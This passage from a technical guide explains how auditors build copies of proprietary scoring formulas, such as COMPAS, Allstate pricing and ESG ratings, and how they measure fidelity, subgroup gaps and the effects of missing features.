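Lending Club's loans raise a different problem, which is hindsight. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008 than for later ones. This pattern was much weaker in the mimic model. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender updated its formula slowly. But some of the gap would exist however often the lender updated it, because the outcome model learned from defaults that happened after the lender had graded the loans, during and after the subprime mortgage crisis.

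A gap is easier to interpret when the lender knew the relevant fact at the time. Gallagher reports that Lending Club's formula appeared to ignore the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan. Borrowers state their own income and can exaggerate it, so a lender has a reason to leave it out. Ignoring the loan's purpose is stranger, since loans to small businesses default far more often than loans for weddings. An auditor could ask the company why its formula appeared to ignore purpose.

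### Allstate's proposed prices in Maryland

Insurance filings occasionally include the equivalent of released scores. The Markup and Consumer Reports (2020) investigated how the American insurer Allstate sets car insurance prices. Allstate usually keeps the details confidential, but The Markup went through hundreds of filings and found one, submitted in Maryland in 2013, that listed prices for 92,792 individual policies. The Markup's *How We Analyzed Allstate's Car Insurance Algorithm* (2020) describes the analysis.

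Allstate had developed a new model of accident risk and wanted to move its customers gradually towards the prices it produced. For each policy, the filing gives three six-month premiums: what the customer was paying, what the new risk model indicated, and what Allstate proposed to charge. The proposed premium depended partly on a secret *retention model*, which estimated how likely the customer was to leave after a price change. The Markup treated the proposed premium as the thing to explain and began with a linear regression:

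proposed = −34.51 + 0.94 × current + 0.12 × risk-based

This formula explains 99.4% of the variation in proposed premiums, but it fails for the customers who matter most. The filing includes two 32-year-old men from the same county whose premiums both had to rise by about 22% to match their risk. One was paying $814.48. The formula predicts about $850 for him, and Allstate proposed $853.65. The other was paying $2,617.42. The formula predicts about $2,810 for him, but Allstate proposed $3,139.87. The overall fit is still high because current premiums vary by thousands of dollars and most proposed changes were small, so almost any formula that includes the current premium will fit well.

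The Markup plotted the regression's errors and found a separate group of 1,831 customers, about 2% of the total. Their premiums would have risen by 9.5 to 20%, while Allstate limited nearly everyone else's increase to about 5%. The reporters then trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to sort customers into those due a large increase, a small increase, or a decrease or no change. It correctly classified 99.69% of the policies held back for testing.

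Most of that accuracy is easy to get, because a premium goes up or down depending on whether the risk-based price is above or below the current one. A rule that used only this comparison and never predicted a large increase would be right about 98% of the time. A better sign of fidelity is that the tree identified 356 of the 366 test customers due a large increase, with only 7 false alarms.

The large increases went to customers who were already paying more than $1,883.97 and whose risk-based premium was at least $381 higher. Customers owed a similar increase but paying less than $1,883.97 would have had a rise of about 5%. The Markup called the result a "suckers list" of big spenders. Allstate's documents support the idea that the current premium mattered, since they list it as an input to both of its retention models. They also list dozens of other inputs, most of which the reporters did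 not have. Some of these may explain why 200 customers who met both conditions still got a small increase.

The Markup also found that the large increases would have fallen disproportionately on men, people aged 41 to 62, and people in postcodes where at least three-quarters of residents were not white. These comparisons use the premiums Allstate proposed, so they would hold even if the decision tree were wrong. They can't show how Allstate would have treated customers of different races within a postcode, because the filing did not record race.

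Allstate raised no specific objection to the statistics, although The Markup had sent it the analysis and code three months before publication. The company said that its plans comply with the law and that this one was meant to limit disruption for customers. It also called the reporting "inaccurate and misleading" because the plan was never used. Nobody in Maryland did pay these prices, because the state rejected the plan as unfairly discriminatory, so the copy shows what Allstate asked to do. Consumer Reports notes that ten other states have allowed Allstate to use a retention model, but the company varies its models by state, so the $1,883.97 cut-off may not apply elsewhere. In a statement quoted by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, Allstate denied ever basing its California premiums on customers' willingness to pay.

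### Sustainability ratings of companies

The closest copies come from finance, where the auditors had nearly all the inputs. Several agencies sell investors ESG ratings, which assess companies' environmental, social and governance records. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) asked six of these agencies for their ratings and the 709 indicators behind them. When an indicator's description was unclear, they interviewed the agency. They used the 924 companies that all six agencies had rated in 2014.

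They sorted the indicators into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and product safety, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. For each agency they then fitted a weighted sum:

rating = Σ wⱼ × (score in category j), with every wⱼ at least 0

The weights minimise the squared error, as in Distill-and-Compare. The condition on wⱼ ensures that doing better in a category never lowers a company's rating. The fit below is R², the share of the variation in ratings that the copy explains. For the last column, the researchers fitted the weights on a random 90% of the companies and tested them on the other 10%.

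| Agency | R², all companies | R², companies held back |
|---|---|---|
| KLD | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| S&P Global | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Moody's ESG | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Refinitiv | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Sustainalytics | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MSCI | 0.79 | 0.74 |

A tenth of the sample is only about 92 companies, so small differences in the last column mean little. Berg and colleagues conclude that more complicated models offer no substantial improvement. That seems right for most of the agencies, but for MSCI a neural network raised the fit on the held-back companies from 0.74 to 0.85. This may be partly because most agencies use different weights for different industries, which a single set of weights can't reproduce. When the researchers used 2017 data instead, the fit for MSCI fell to 0.68. They also had to treat missing indicators as poor performance, which the agencies may not do.

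Because all six copies used the same categories, Berg and colleagues could examine why the agencies disagree so much about the same companies. The correlations between their ratings range from 0.38 to 0.71. Different weights account for only 6% of the disagreement. Another 38% comes from rating different things, as when one agency considers lobbying and another does not. The remaining 56% comes from measuring the same thing differently. For example, whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people is a matter of public record, yet two agencies' scores for it had a correlation of only 0.59.

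The regression recovers the weights but takes the category scores as given, so a company that wants to know why one agency rated it poorly would usually learn more by asking how that agency measured it than by studying even a near-perfect copy of the formula.

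## Measuring how closely a copy matches

The studies described so far measured closeness in different ways. Tan and colleagues reported the root mean squared error of their COMPAS copy, Berg and colleagues reported R² for sustainability ratings, and The Markup counted how many insurance customers its copy classified correctly. Readers can't compare these figures directly, because a copy can do well on one measure and badly on another.

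### What each measure leaves out

Suppose ten people have target scores from 1 to 10, with one person at each score, and 8 or more counts as high risk. Copy A gives everyone 2 points too few. Copy B is right except that it swaps the people who scored 7 and 8. Copy C is right about the top three people but puts the other seven in reverse order.

| | RMSE | R² | Rank correlation | Agreement on who is high risk |
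|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 2.0 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 80% |
| Copy B | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 80% |
| Copy C | 3.3 | −0.36 | 0.32 | 100% |

*Root mean squared error* (RMSE) is easy to read because it is in the units of the score, but it doesn't show how the errors are spread. An RMSE of 2 could mean that a copy is off by two points for everyone, as copy A is, or that it is exactly right for three-quarters of people and off by four points for the rest.

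*R²* compares the copy's squared errors with those of a rule that gives everyone the average score s̄:

R² = 1 − Σ(sᵢ − g(zᵢ))² / Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²

A perfect copy has an R² of 1, and copy C's is negative because it does worse than predicting the average score for everyone. R² depends heavily on how much people's scores vary. If a copy's RMSE is 10 points, its R² is 0.96 among people whose scores have a standard deviation of 50, but only 0.56 where the standard deviation is 15. Adding a few people with extreme scores can therefore raise R² without making the copy any more accurate.

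The average is also a very easy baseline to beat. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) uses a similar measure but lets the auditor choose the reference rule. For Allstate's proposed premiums, a sensible reference would be each customer's current premium, which was already close to the proposed one for most people.

*Rank correlation* compares only the order in which the copy and the target place people. It suits an agency that investigates its highest-ranked cases, whatever their scores. *Petal-X* (2024) used it to check simplified copies of SCORE2, a heart-disease risk score. The researchers judged whether the copies were close enough by comparing them with SCORE2's own graphical charts, which are also approximations. Rank correlation is a poor guide when the threshold is a fixed score, because a copy can rank everyone perfectly and still miss high-risk people, as Copy A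 does with two of the three.

*Agreement at a threshold* is the share of people whom the copy and the target place on the same side. It is usually the measure closest to what happens to people, but it can be high even for a poor copy when few people are above the threshold. If the target labels 10% of people high risk, a copy that labels nobody high risk agrees with it 90% of the time. Agreement also doesn't count differences in scores that leave a person on the same side of the threshold, so copy C has perfect agreement despite such differences.

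### Matching the score, predicting the outcome, and being the same function

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) studies how attackers could steal a model by querying it. It distinguishes three goals that auditors also need to keep separate. A *functionally equivalent* copy gives the same output as the original for every possible input. *Fidelity* only requires the copy to agree with the original on a stated population, such as the defendants in one county, and *accuracy* only requires correct predictions.

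A copy's fidelity and accuracy can differ a great deal. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear copy to the network's predictions. The copy had an R² of 0.92 against the network but only 0.67 against the actual costs. A linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise found only a weak correlation between small language models' task performance and how closely they matched the larger models they were trained to imitate.

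Auditors usually cannot build a functionally equivalent copy, one that matches the original on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that copying some networks exactly would take exponentially many queries, because the networks do something unusual on only a tiny fraction of inputs. Auditors who rely on released records face a simpler version of this problem. If a formula has a special rule for 17-year-olds and the file contains no 17-year-olds, a copy can match every score in the file and still score 17-year-olds wrongly. Even a copy that gives everyone the same score as the original may use different features.

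### Testing on people the copy has not seen

A flexible enough model can memorise its training data. For example, a decision tree with a separate branch for every defendant would reproduce every score in that data but might be useless for anyone else. Auditors therefore fit the copy on some cases and measure fidelity on others. Tan and colleagues held back 15% of people for testing in each of their random splits. This precaution mattered for Berg and colleagues' copy of the Refinitiv ratings, which did clearly worse on companies held back from fitting.

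If a defendant appears in the file several times, all of that person's records should go on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the copy will be tested on people it was trained on. An auditor who tries twenty models and keeps the one with the best test result should also test that model on a further set of people, because part of its advantage over the others is probably luck.

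Testing a copy on a randomly held-out part of the file only measures how closely it matches the original score for people like those in the file. Eshbaugh trained a neural network and a linear copy of it on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of areas by income. The copy's R² against the network was about 0.65 on held-out data from the same income range, but 0.29 in the lowest-income tenth of areas. A similar drop could occur when an auditor fits a copy in one county and applies it in a poorer one, and the auditor could not detect it without some real scores from the poorer county.

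### Why leftover error needs an explanation

Whether someone is rearrested depends partly on chance, so even an excellent outcome model makes many mistakes. Tan and colleagues' best model of reoffending in Broward County ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 75% of the time, and that may be close to the best anyone can do with those data. Chance doesn't limit a copy, because COMPAS and the other scores in this reference are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same score. A copy built with every input, the right form of equation and correct data would reproduce the score exactly, as the copy of the stop-and-frisk score did.

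The leftover error can be split in two:

average of (s − g(z))² = average variance of s among people with the same z + average of (mean s for that z − g(z))²

A copy's error has two parts. The first comes from features that are missing from the auditor's data or recorded wrongly. Suppose two men have the same age, charge and criminal record in the data, but one has a score of 3 and the other a 7. A formula that uses only those features must give both men the same score, so the best it can do is give each a 5, which is off by two points. The second part of the error comes from a copy with the wrong form or too little training data.

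To estimate how much of the variation in scores the available features can't explain, an auditor can find people with identical features and measure how much their scores differ. This works well with a few coarse features, but when there are many detailed ones, hardly anyone has a match. The auditor can also check whether more flexible models or larger samples reduce the error, as Tan and colleagues did with COMPAS.

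Some errors have innocent causes. If the target score is a whole number and the copy's is not, rounding alone produces an RMSE of about 0.3. If the owner changed the formula partway through the period, people with identical features will have different scores, and the date becomes a missing input. Neural networks are also hard to copy exactly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained copies with the same design as the original network, and none reached 100% agreement with it. But most of the scores covered here are thought to be much simpler, and an auditor who can't explain the last tenth of the variation in a weighted sum should assume that something is missing.

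### What an R² of 0.90 means at a threshold

Suppose the target and the copy are jointly normal and the copy has an R² of 0.90, so the correlation between them is √0.90, or about 0.95. Suppose also that an agency acts on the tenth of people with the highest target scores, and the auditor uses the copy to identify them. The table gives the share of the copy's top tenth who are also in the target's top tenth.

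| R² of the copy | Share of its top tenth who are in the target's |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47% |
| 0.80 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 78% |
| 0.95 | 84% |
| 0.99 | 93% |

With an R² of 0.90, the copy and the target would agree on 78 of the 100 highest-scoring people in every 1,000. The copy would wrongly include 22 people and leave out another 22. The two would still classify about 96% of all people the same way, because nearly everyone is far below the threshold for the top 100.

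The mistakes cluster near the cut-off. A person at the copy's 99th percentile is almost certain to be in the target's top tenth, but someone who only just makes the copy's top tenth has about a 42% chance. Burger found a similar pattern on artificial data when he fitted simple copies around 50 points where a neural network was almost evenly split between two answers. The average squared error was 0.109 close to those points and 0.054 over the wider area. Claims about borderline cases therefore require a much closer match than claims about people with very high or very low scores.

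Fitting by least squares pulls uncertain predictions towards the average, so the copy will flag too few people if the auditor applies the agency's own cut-off to the copy's scores rather than taking the copy's top tenth. A copy with an R² of 0.90 will flag 8.8% of people instead of 10%, and one with an R² of 0.50 will flag 3.5%.

Real scores are rarely normally distributed, so auditors should count the overlap in their own data rather than read it off the table. Real scores can also correlate highly and still put many people in different bands. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, compared credit scores sold to consumers with scores sold to lenders, using 200,000 files from each of the three national credit bureaus. Its *Analysis of Differences between Consumer- and Creditor-Purchased Credit Scores* (2012) reported correlations generally above 0.90. But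 when the CFPB divided people into four bands of credit quality, two scores put the same person in the same band only 73 to 80% of the time.

How much a difference of a few points matters depends on where the lender's thresholds are. At the time, the mortgage company Fannie Mae generally would not buy loans to people with FICO scores under 620, so a few points could decide whether someone got a home loan. But the New York Fed says that moving from 525 to 550 is unlikely to change a borrower's access to credit much. Scores can also differ by far more than a few points. In *VantageScore Uptake Matches Expectations*, Hollier (2026) reports that a newer mortgage score can differ from the classic FICO score by up to 100 points.

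### How a good copy can be wrong about a small group

A copy can agree with the target on 95% of people and still get the gap between two groups wrong by 50 percentage points. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to one group. The target labels 50 of them high risk, and 90 of the other 900, so its rates are 50% and 10%. If the copy labels none of those 50 people high risk but matches the target on everyone else, it misclassifies half the group, and its rates are 0% and 10%. An auditor relying on the copy would report that the score slightly favours the smaller group, when the score actually labels people in that group high risk five times as often as everyone else.

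This is the worst case for those numbers, and there is a general formula for it. Let d be the overall disagreement rate and q the smaller group's share of the population. Let d₁ be the disagreement rate inside the smaller group and d₂ the rate among everyone else. Then

d = q × d₁ + (1 − q) × d₂

The copy's high-risk rate for a group can't be wrong by more than the disagreement rate in that group, so the gap between the groups can't be wrong by more than d₁ + d₂. Since q is no larger than 1 − q, the right-hand side above is at least q × (d₁ + d₂). Dividing by q gives

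error in the gap ≤ d₁ + d₂ ≤ d / q

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, prove this bound for a regulator who learns a company's model by querying it. An auditor who wants to be sure of measuring the gap to within 5 points for a group that makes up a tenth of the population needs a copy that disagrees with the target on no more than 0.5% of people. If the two groups are the same size, the copy can disagree on up to 2.5%.

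Real errors will seldom all fall in one group and in the same direction. If the copy had wrongly labelled 25 members of the small group high risk and wrongly cleared another 25, its rate for the group would have been exactly right, even though half the members would have been mislabelled. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove that the error in the gap between two groups' rates equals the difference between the groups' average signed errors. A copy that overstates the high-risk rate by three points in both groups therefore still gets the gap right.

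An auditor who has real scores and knows each person's group can measure the gap directly from those scores. The bound matters when the auditor applies the copy to people whose real scores are unavailable, or when the test data don't record race or sex. It then holds only if the disagreement rate among the new people is no higher than it was in the test.

### Gaps in fidelity that researchers have measured

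Balagopalan and colleagues tested how much a copy's agreement with the original model varies between groups. They trained neural networks on four public datasets, then trained two simple models to copy each network's predictions, an additive model like the one Tan and colleagues used and a small decision tree. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each copy's average agreement with the network and its agreement for the group it matched worst.

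| What the network predicted | Groups | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | sex | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | race (five groups) | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | sex | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | race (two groups) | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The shortfalls on the bar exam data are worrying, but those on the other datasets, including the one on reoffending, are small. The researchers also had the network's inputs and could get its prediction for anyone, advantages that auditors of proprietary scores usually lack. LIME, a popular explanation method that fits a separate copy around each person, did worse on the bar exam data. Its overall agreement was above 85%, but one group had a shortfall of 21.4 points.

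The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of copy. When a decision tree imitated a logistic regression on the intensive care data, the tree's agreement with the regression was only 0.6 points below average for the worse-served sex. But on a measure of how well the tree ranked patients, men and women differed by 8.1 points.

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, used simulated data to find out why a copy might match the original less closely for one group than another. When a group had few members in the training data, the gap was at most 1.6 points. The largest gap, 27.6 points, arose when a feature was related to the outcome differently in the two groups. A simple copy tends to fit one relationship to everyone, so it fails where the original has learned a different one for each group. This suggests that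 collecting more records from a small group may not help unless the copy can also treat that group differently.

Newer work finds uneven results in other kinds of model:

- *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) compared a large model with a smaller copy on census income data. The gap between racial groups in how often the models predicted a high income grew from 24.0 to 25.6 points, while the gap between men and women shrank slightly, from 18.0 to 17.6. Some of the racial groups may have had as few as 20 people in the test, so the change could easily be noise.
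- *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tested a language model that imitates survey respondents, which is only loosely comparable to copying a score. A coefficient of agreement with the real answers was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives, though the researchers call the subgroup results suggestive because the groups were small.
- Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, studied methods that pick out which words influenced a language model's answer. Across five models and three tasks, one of which used COMPAS records turned into text, these methods were often more faithful for one gender than the other.

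The disadvantaged group doesn't always get the worse copy. Balagopalan and colleagues sometimes found the lowest fidelity in the majority group. In the CFPB's study, different credit scores agreed more closely for people in lower-income and high-minority postcodes, probably because the scores agree better below the median, where more of those people fall. An auditor can't guess which group will have the lowest fidelity, so it has to be measured in each one.

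### What an auditor should publish

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers who compress a model should report what the smaller version loses, and not just the headline score it keeps. The same standard would suit auditors, who could meet it with a page of figures:

- the number of people in the test, where and when the owner scored them, which version of the score they received, and confirmation that none of them helped to fit the copy
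- the RMSE in score points, the average signed error, and the standard deviation of the target scores, from which readers can work out R²
- the same error for a simple reference rule, such as last year's price or a formula with only age and prior arrests
- at every threshold that the agency or company really uses, the number of people whom both the copy and the target flag, whom only the copy flags, whom only the target flags, and whom neither flags
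- those four counts again for each group the audit draws conclusions about, with the average signed error in the group
- how much scores vary among people with identical features, if there are enough of them to tell
- the copy's accuracy at predicting outcomes, if the auditor measured it, under a separate heading

The four counts for each group are the most useful because readers can calculate agreement, the share of flagged people the copy finds, and the error in the gap from them. Each rate also needs a margin of error. If a copy agrees with the target on 90 of 100 people in a group, the true rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%. When a group has only 20 people in the test, the auditor should publish the counts and draw no conclusion about fidelity in that group.

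## What missing and undisclosed features do to a copy

When a copy of a fixed formula can't match the real scores, the auditor's data probably lack something the owner uses. Missing features also distort the weights of the features the auditor does have. The copy's error doesn't reveal this distortion, which can be worst in copies that match the real scores closely.

### One missing feature

Suppose the target score is

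S = 2X + 3Z

where X measures a person's past arrests and Z measures how often the person has broken the terms of supervision. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The auditor has the scores and X, but not Z, and looks for the weight w that makes wX as close as possible to S. Least squares gives the covariance of S and X divided by the variance of X. If r is the correlation between X and Z, then

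w = 2 + 3r

The variance of S is 4 + 9 + 12r, so the share of it that the copy explains is

R² = (2 + 3r)² / (13 + 12r)

| Correlation of X and Z | Copy's weight on X (true weight 2) | R² | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.64 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.93 | 1.3 |

If arrests and broken terms are unrelated, the copy has the right weight on arrests but predicts scores badly. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts scores very well, but its weight on arrests is more than twice the true one. People with many arrests have usually broken many terms too, so the weight on arrests also includes much of the effect of broken terms, the missing feature. With a negative correlation, the two effects partly cancel, and an auditor might report that arrests hardly matter.

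The copy's predictions are still the best anyone can make from X alone for these people. But the copy incorrectly predicts how the score would change if X changed and Z did not. Suppose a defendant finds that a clerk recorded too many arrests, and correcting the file lowers X by 1. The copy in the last row predicts that the score will fall by 4.7, but it will fall by only 2.

The copy's accuracy also depends on how strongly X and Z are correlated. If the auditor applies the last copy in a county where the correlation is 0.5, its R² drops from 0.93 to 0.57 and its RMSE rises from 1.3 to 2.9, even though the owner uses the same formula in both places.

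*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) gives the general rule for linear models. An available feature's weight in the copy equals its true weight plus the missing feature's true weight times a slope. The slope is the average change in the missing feature when the available one rises by one unit and the other available features stay the same. A feature that the target ignores can therefore get a large weight in the copy. For example, if the target's formula were 3Z and the copy used X instead, X would get a weight of 2.7 at a correlation of 0.9.

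If the owner has disclosed that Z is an input, the auditor may be able to find another study that recorded both features and work out at least whether the copy's weight is too high or too low. The auditor can't do this if Z is undisclosed.

### A copy that uses race when the target does not

Suppose the auditor has X and each person's race, recorded as 0 or 1, while the target is still 2X + 3Z and doesn't use race. Suppose also that among people with the same X, those in group 1 have an average Z 0.4 higher than those in group 0. The copy will then add 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points for being in group 1.

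If X has the same average in both groups, the real scores also differ by 1.2 points on average, so the copy gets the size of the gap right but misidentifies its source. Leaving race out doesn't solve the problem, because a copy based on X alone would give both groups the same average score, and an auditor using it would report no gap.

Something like this probably happened with COMPAS. Tan and colleagues found that their copy gave Black defendants higher scores than white defendants whose other recorded features were the same, although ProPublica reports that race is not among the COMPAS questions. In their copy of Chicago's police score, race had no effect on the score, but the data for that copy apparently contained every feature the formula used.

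Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, describe the same problem in studies of human decisions. If loan officers consider payment history, and it correlates with race but is missing from the data, a regression can suggest discrimination where there is none. Jung and colleagues call this kind of omission "the rule rather than the exception".

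They also warn against the opposite mistake, which is controlling for a feature through which the discrimination happens. American lenders once denied mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining. A study that controlled for neighbourhood would have found no racial discrimination, because the lenders discriminated through neighbourhood. Similarly, an auditor who adds postcode to a copy may see the weight on race shrink to zero. That is good evidence that the formula doesn't use race directly, but not that it treats the groups alike.

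### Testing for missing features

Tan and colleagues devised a way to test for missing features without knowing what they are. It compares the errors of the mimic model with those of the outcome model. Suppose the data lack a record of drug use, and drug use raises both the COMPAS score and the chance of rearrest. Heavy users will then tend to have higher scores than the mimic model predicts, and to be rearrested more often than the outcome model predicts. If the two models' errors are positively correlated, the data probably lack a feature that matters to both the score and the outcome.

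For COMPAS, the 95% interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, and two rank-based measures gave similar results. The intervals for the other three scores were all close to zero, and none went above 0.03. The COMPAS result fits the earlier finding that more data barely improved the mimic model.

A correlation of about 0.1 may seem too small to matter. Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, derive a formula that helps to interpret it. They study what happens when researchers control for a summary of some information instead of all of it, which is also the position of an auditor with only some of a score's inputs. Applied to a score, their result is

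correlation of the errors = λ × √(R²ₛ × R²ₒ)

R²ₛ is the share of the mimic model's squared error that the missing information would remove, and R²ₒ is the same share for the outcome model. λ is the correlation between the two missing parts. The inputs together fully determine the score, so R²ₛ is 1 if the mimic model makes the best use of the features it has. Since λ can't be more than 1, R²ₒ must be at least the square of the correlation between the two models' errors, which for COMPAS is between 1% and 1.7%. If λ were 0.5, R²ₒ would be between 4% and 7%. Rearrest depends so much on chance that even an important missing feature may explain only a few per cent of the outcome model's error. This calculation assumes signed errors, but Tan and colleagues' notation leaves unclear whether they are signed.

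The test has several blind spots:

- **Features that don't predict the outcome.** If a court's score depended on something with no bearing on reoffending, only the mimic model's errors would reflect it, and the correlation would be zero. This is unfortunate, because an irrelevant input is just what an auditor would want to find.
- **Unrelated gaps.** The score might use a missing record of employment while reoffending depends on a missing record of drug use. If the two are unrelated once the available features are accounted for, λ is zero.
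- **Effects that cancel.** A missing feature might raise everyone's score but go with more reoffending among the young and less among the old. Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez (2026), in *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure*, explain that tests based on correlated errors only check an average, so opposite effects can cancel out.
- **Features that the available data nearly duplicate.** Suppose the outcome is Z plus random noise with nine times the variance of Z. The errors would have a correlation of 0.32 if X and Z were unrelated, but only 0.14 if X and Z had a correlation of 0.9. The test is therefore weaker in the cases where the weight on X is most misleading.

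More sophisticated tests can fix only some of these problems. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) proves that no test can keep false alarms rare for every possible dataset and still have real power to detect dependence.

The test can also give a false alarm. If the mimic and outcome models both miss the same combination of features, such as youth and a serious charge, their errors may be correlated even though the data are complete. This seems less likely for COMPAS, since random forests, which can represent such combinations, copied the score no better.

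A result near zero is weak evidence that the data are complete. The Lending Club data passed the test, yet the best copy was off by about 2.5 points on a scale from 2 to 36. The lender may have used features that don't predict default, or combined the available features in ways that none of the models could represent.

### Simulated audits with incomplete data

Zaccour and colleagues measured how much incomplete data can mislead an auditor. Besides the Georgia parole data, they used survey records on about 222,000 low-income people in New York State, and trained a model to predict who had public health insurance. They split each dataset at random 100 times, giving 70% of the records to the simulated owner and 30% to the auditor. The auditor had to estimate the gap between Black and white people in the model's predictions or error rates.

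One auditor could run the owner's model on the records. Another had no access to the model or its outputs, so had to train a copy on 70% of the audit records and measure the gap on the other 30%. The researchers removed features or individual values and checked how often the new estimates fell inside the 95% interval from an audit that used complete data and the owner's model. The table shows averages over both datasets, three measures of the gap, and versions of the models with small and large gaps.

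| What is missing | Owner's model | Retrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 69% |
| The least important of 18 features | 60% | 25% |
| The 6 least important | 26% | 24% |
| The 12 least important | 15% | 17% |
| 1% of key values in the disadvantaged group | 72% | 25% |
| 5% of key values in the disadvantaged group | 37% | 26% |
| 20% of key values in the disadvantaged group | 6% | 21% |

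The retrained copy starts with only 69% of the estimates inside the interval because most of the records go into training it. To reach 90% on the parole data, the auditor would need roughly 20,000 records instead of 7,750. Most of the increase would replace the records used for training, leaving about 6,000 of the 20,000 for measuring the gap.

In the rows for missing values, the researchers deleted values of the model's five most important features, only for the disadvantaged group. When they deleted just 1% of these values, the retrained copy's figure fell from 69% to 25%. Oddly, deleting 20% did hardly any more harm. Some other difference between the experiments probably explains part of the drop, especially since the copies' estimates never fell inside the interval in the large-gap cases once any values were missing. The figures for the owner's model fall steadily as more values are deleted,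 so they are a better guide to how much missing values matter.

An estimate outside the interval may still lead to the right conclusion. Zaccour and colleagues found that auditors could often tell which group was worse off, or that the groups differed little. But in the cases where the gap was large, missing features pushed the estimates towards zero, so an auditor could report a small disparity or none. The example of a copy based on X alone shows how this can happen.

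The researchers removed the least important features first, which makes the results look better than they might be in practice, because an auditor of COMPAS can't choose which questions are missing. The simulated auditor also knew the owner's model type and settings. Zaccour and colleagues warn that without such knowledge and well-matched data, audits based on retrained copies are very likely to mislead.

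An auditor can avoid most of these problems by getting the real scores. If a file contains the scores the owner calculated, deleting other columns doesn't change the gap between groups. Group totals from the owner also work, even with some random noise added to protect privacy. With full samples and moderate noise, every estimate from such totals fell inside the interval. Synthetic records, which software generates to resemble real people, hid most or all of the disparity, and none of their estimates in the large-gap cases fell inside the interval.

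### Blanks, new versions and overrides

Sometimes the auditor has every column the formula uses but not the exact values the owner's software used, often because some entries are blank. Suppose a formula adds half a point for each past arrest, and the owner's software treats a blank as zero. If the average is four arrests and the auditor fills blanks with that average, each person with a blank gets two points too many. If 20% of one group have blanks and only 5% of another, the copy will misstate the gap between the groups' average scores by 0.3 points.

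A zero may be a missing value recorded as zero, which could explain some of the people with no arrests in Chicago's file. An auditor who has the real scores can give blanks their own weight in the copy. If people with blanks score about the same as otherwise similar people with four arrests, the owner probably fills in blanks with an average.

If the owner changes the formula during the period, a single copy will blend the versions. For example, if the weight on X rises from 2 to 3 halfway through, the copy will settle on about 2.5. A change can also look like bias. Suppose a new version adds one point to everyone's score, and 60% of one group's records come from after the change, compared with 40% of another's. A copy that includes group membership but not the date will add 0.2 points for belonging to the first group.

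Tan and colleagues report that Lending Club says it refreshes its models periodically. They included the year of each loan in their copy, which allows for changes between years but not within a year. An auditor can look for an unannounced change by plotting the copy's errors by date. A sudden jump in errors for all kinds of people suggests a new version, while a gradual drift may mean that a missing feature has become more or less common.

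Human overrides matter when the released file contains final ratings instead of the computer's scores. If staff overrode a tenth of COMPAS ratings, as Northpointe expects, and moved each by three points, even a perfect copy of the formula would have an RMSE of 0.95 against the final ratings. If they raised a tenth of one group's ratings by three points and changed no others, a copy fitted to the final ratings would add 0.3 points for membership of that group. The disparity would be real, but an auditor relying on the copy would attribute it to the software instead of the staff. The simplest remedy is to request both the computed and the final scores.

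With both scores, an auditor can also ask whether staff who override a score know something that isn't in the file. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) proposes a test of whether a person's predictions contain information about the outcome that the recorded features do not. It applies the test to emergency-room doctors deciding whom to admit to hospital, with a standard risk score for comparison. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose actions may change what happens to the students. The same problem arises in court, where a person detained because a judge overrode the score has little chance to be rearrested, so the override may look mistaken even if it was justified.

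### How wrong an unseen feature could make a weight

An auditor who can't obtain a missing feature can still calculate how much difference it could make. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. Cinelli and Hazlett express the error in a weight in terms of two shares. R²ₓ is the share of the variation in X that the unseen features explain, and R²ₛ is the share of the copy's squared error that they explain, in both cases after accounting for the other available features. Then

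error in the weight on X ≤ √(R²ₛ × R²ₓ / (1 − R²ₓ)) × (RMSE of the copy / standard deviation of X)

The standard deviation is for the part of X that the other available features don't explain. In most research, R²ₛ is a guess because some of the leftover variation is random. A score has no random part, so the auditor can set R²ₛ to 1, attributing all the leftover error to unseen features, and then has only R²ₓ to judge. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) gives this simpler bound and extends the approach to flexible machine-learned models, where it applies to the average effect of changing a feature.

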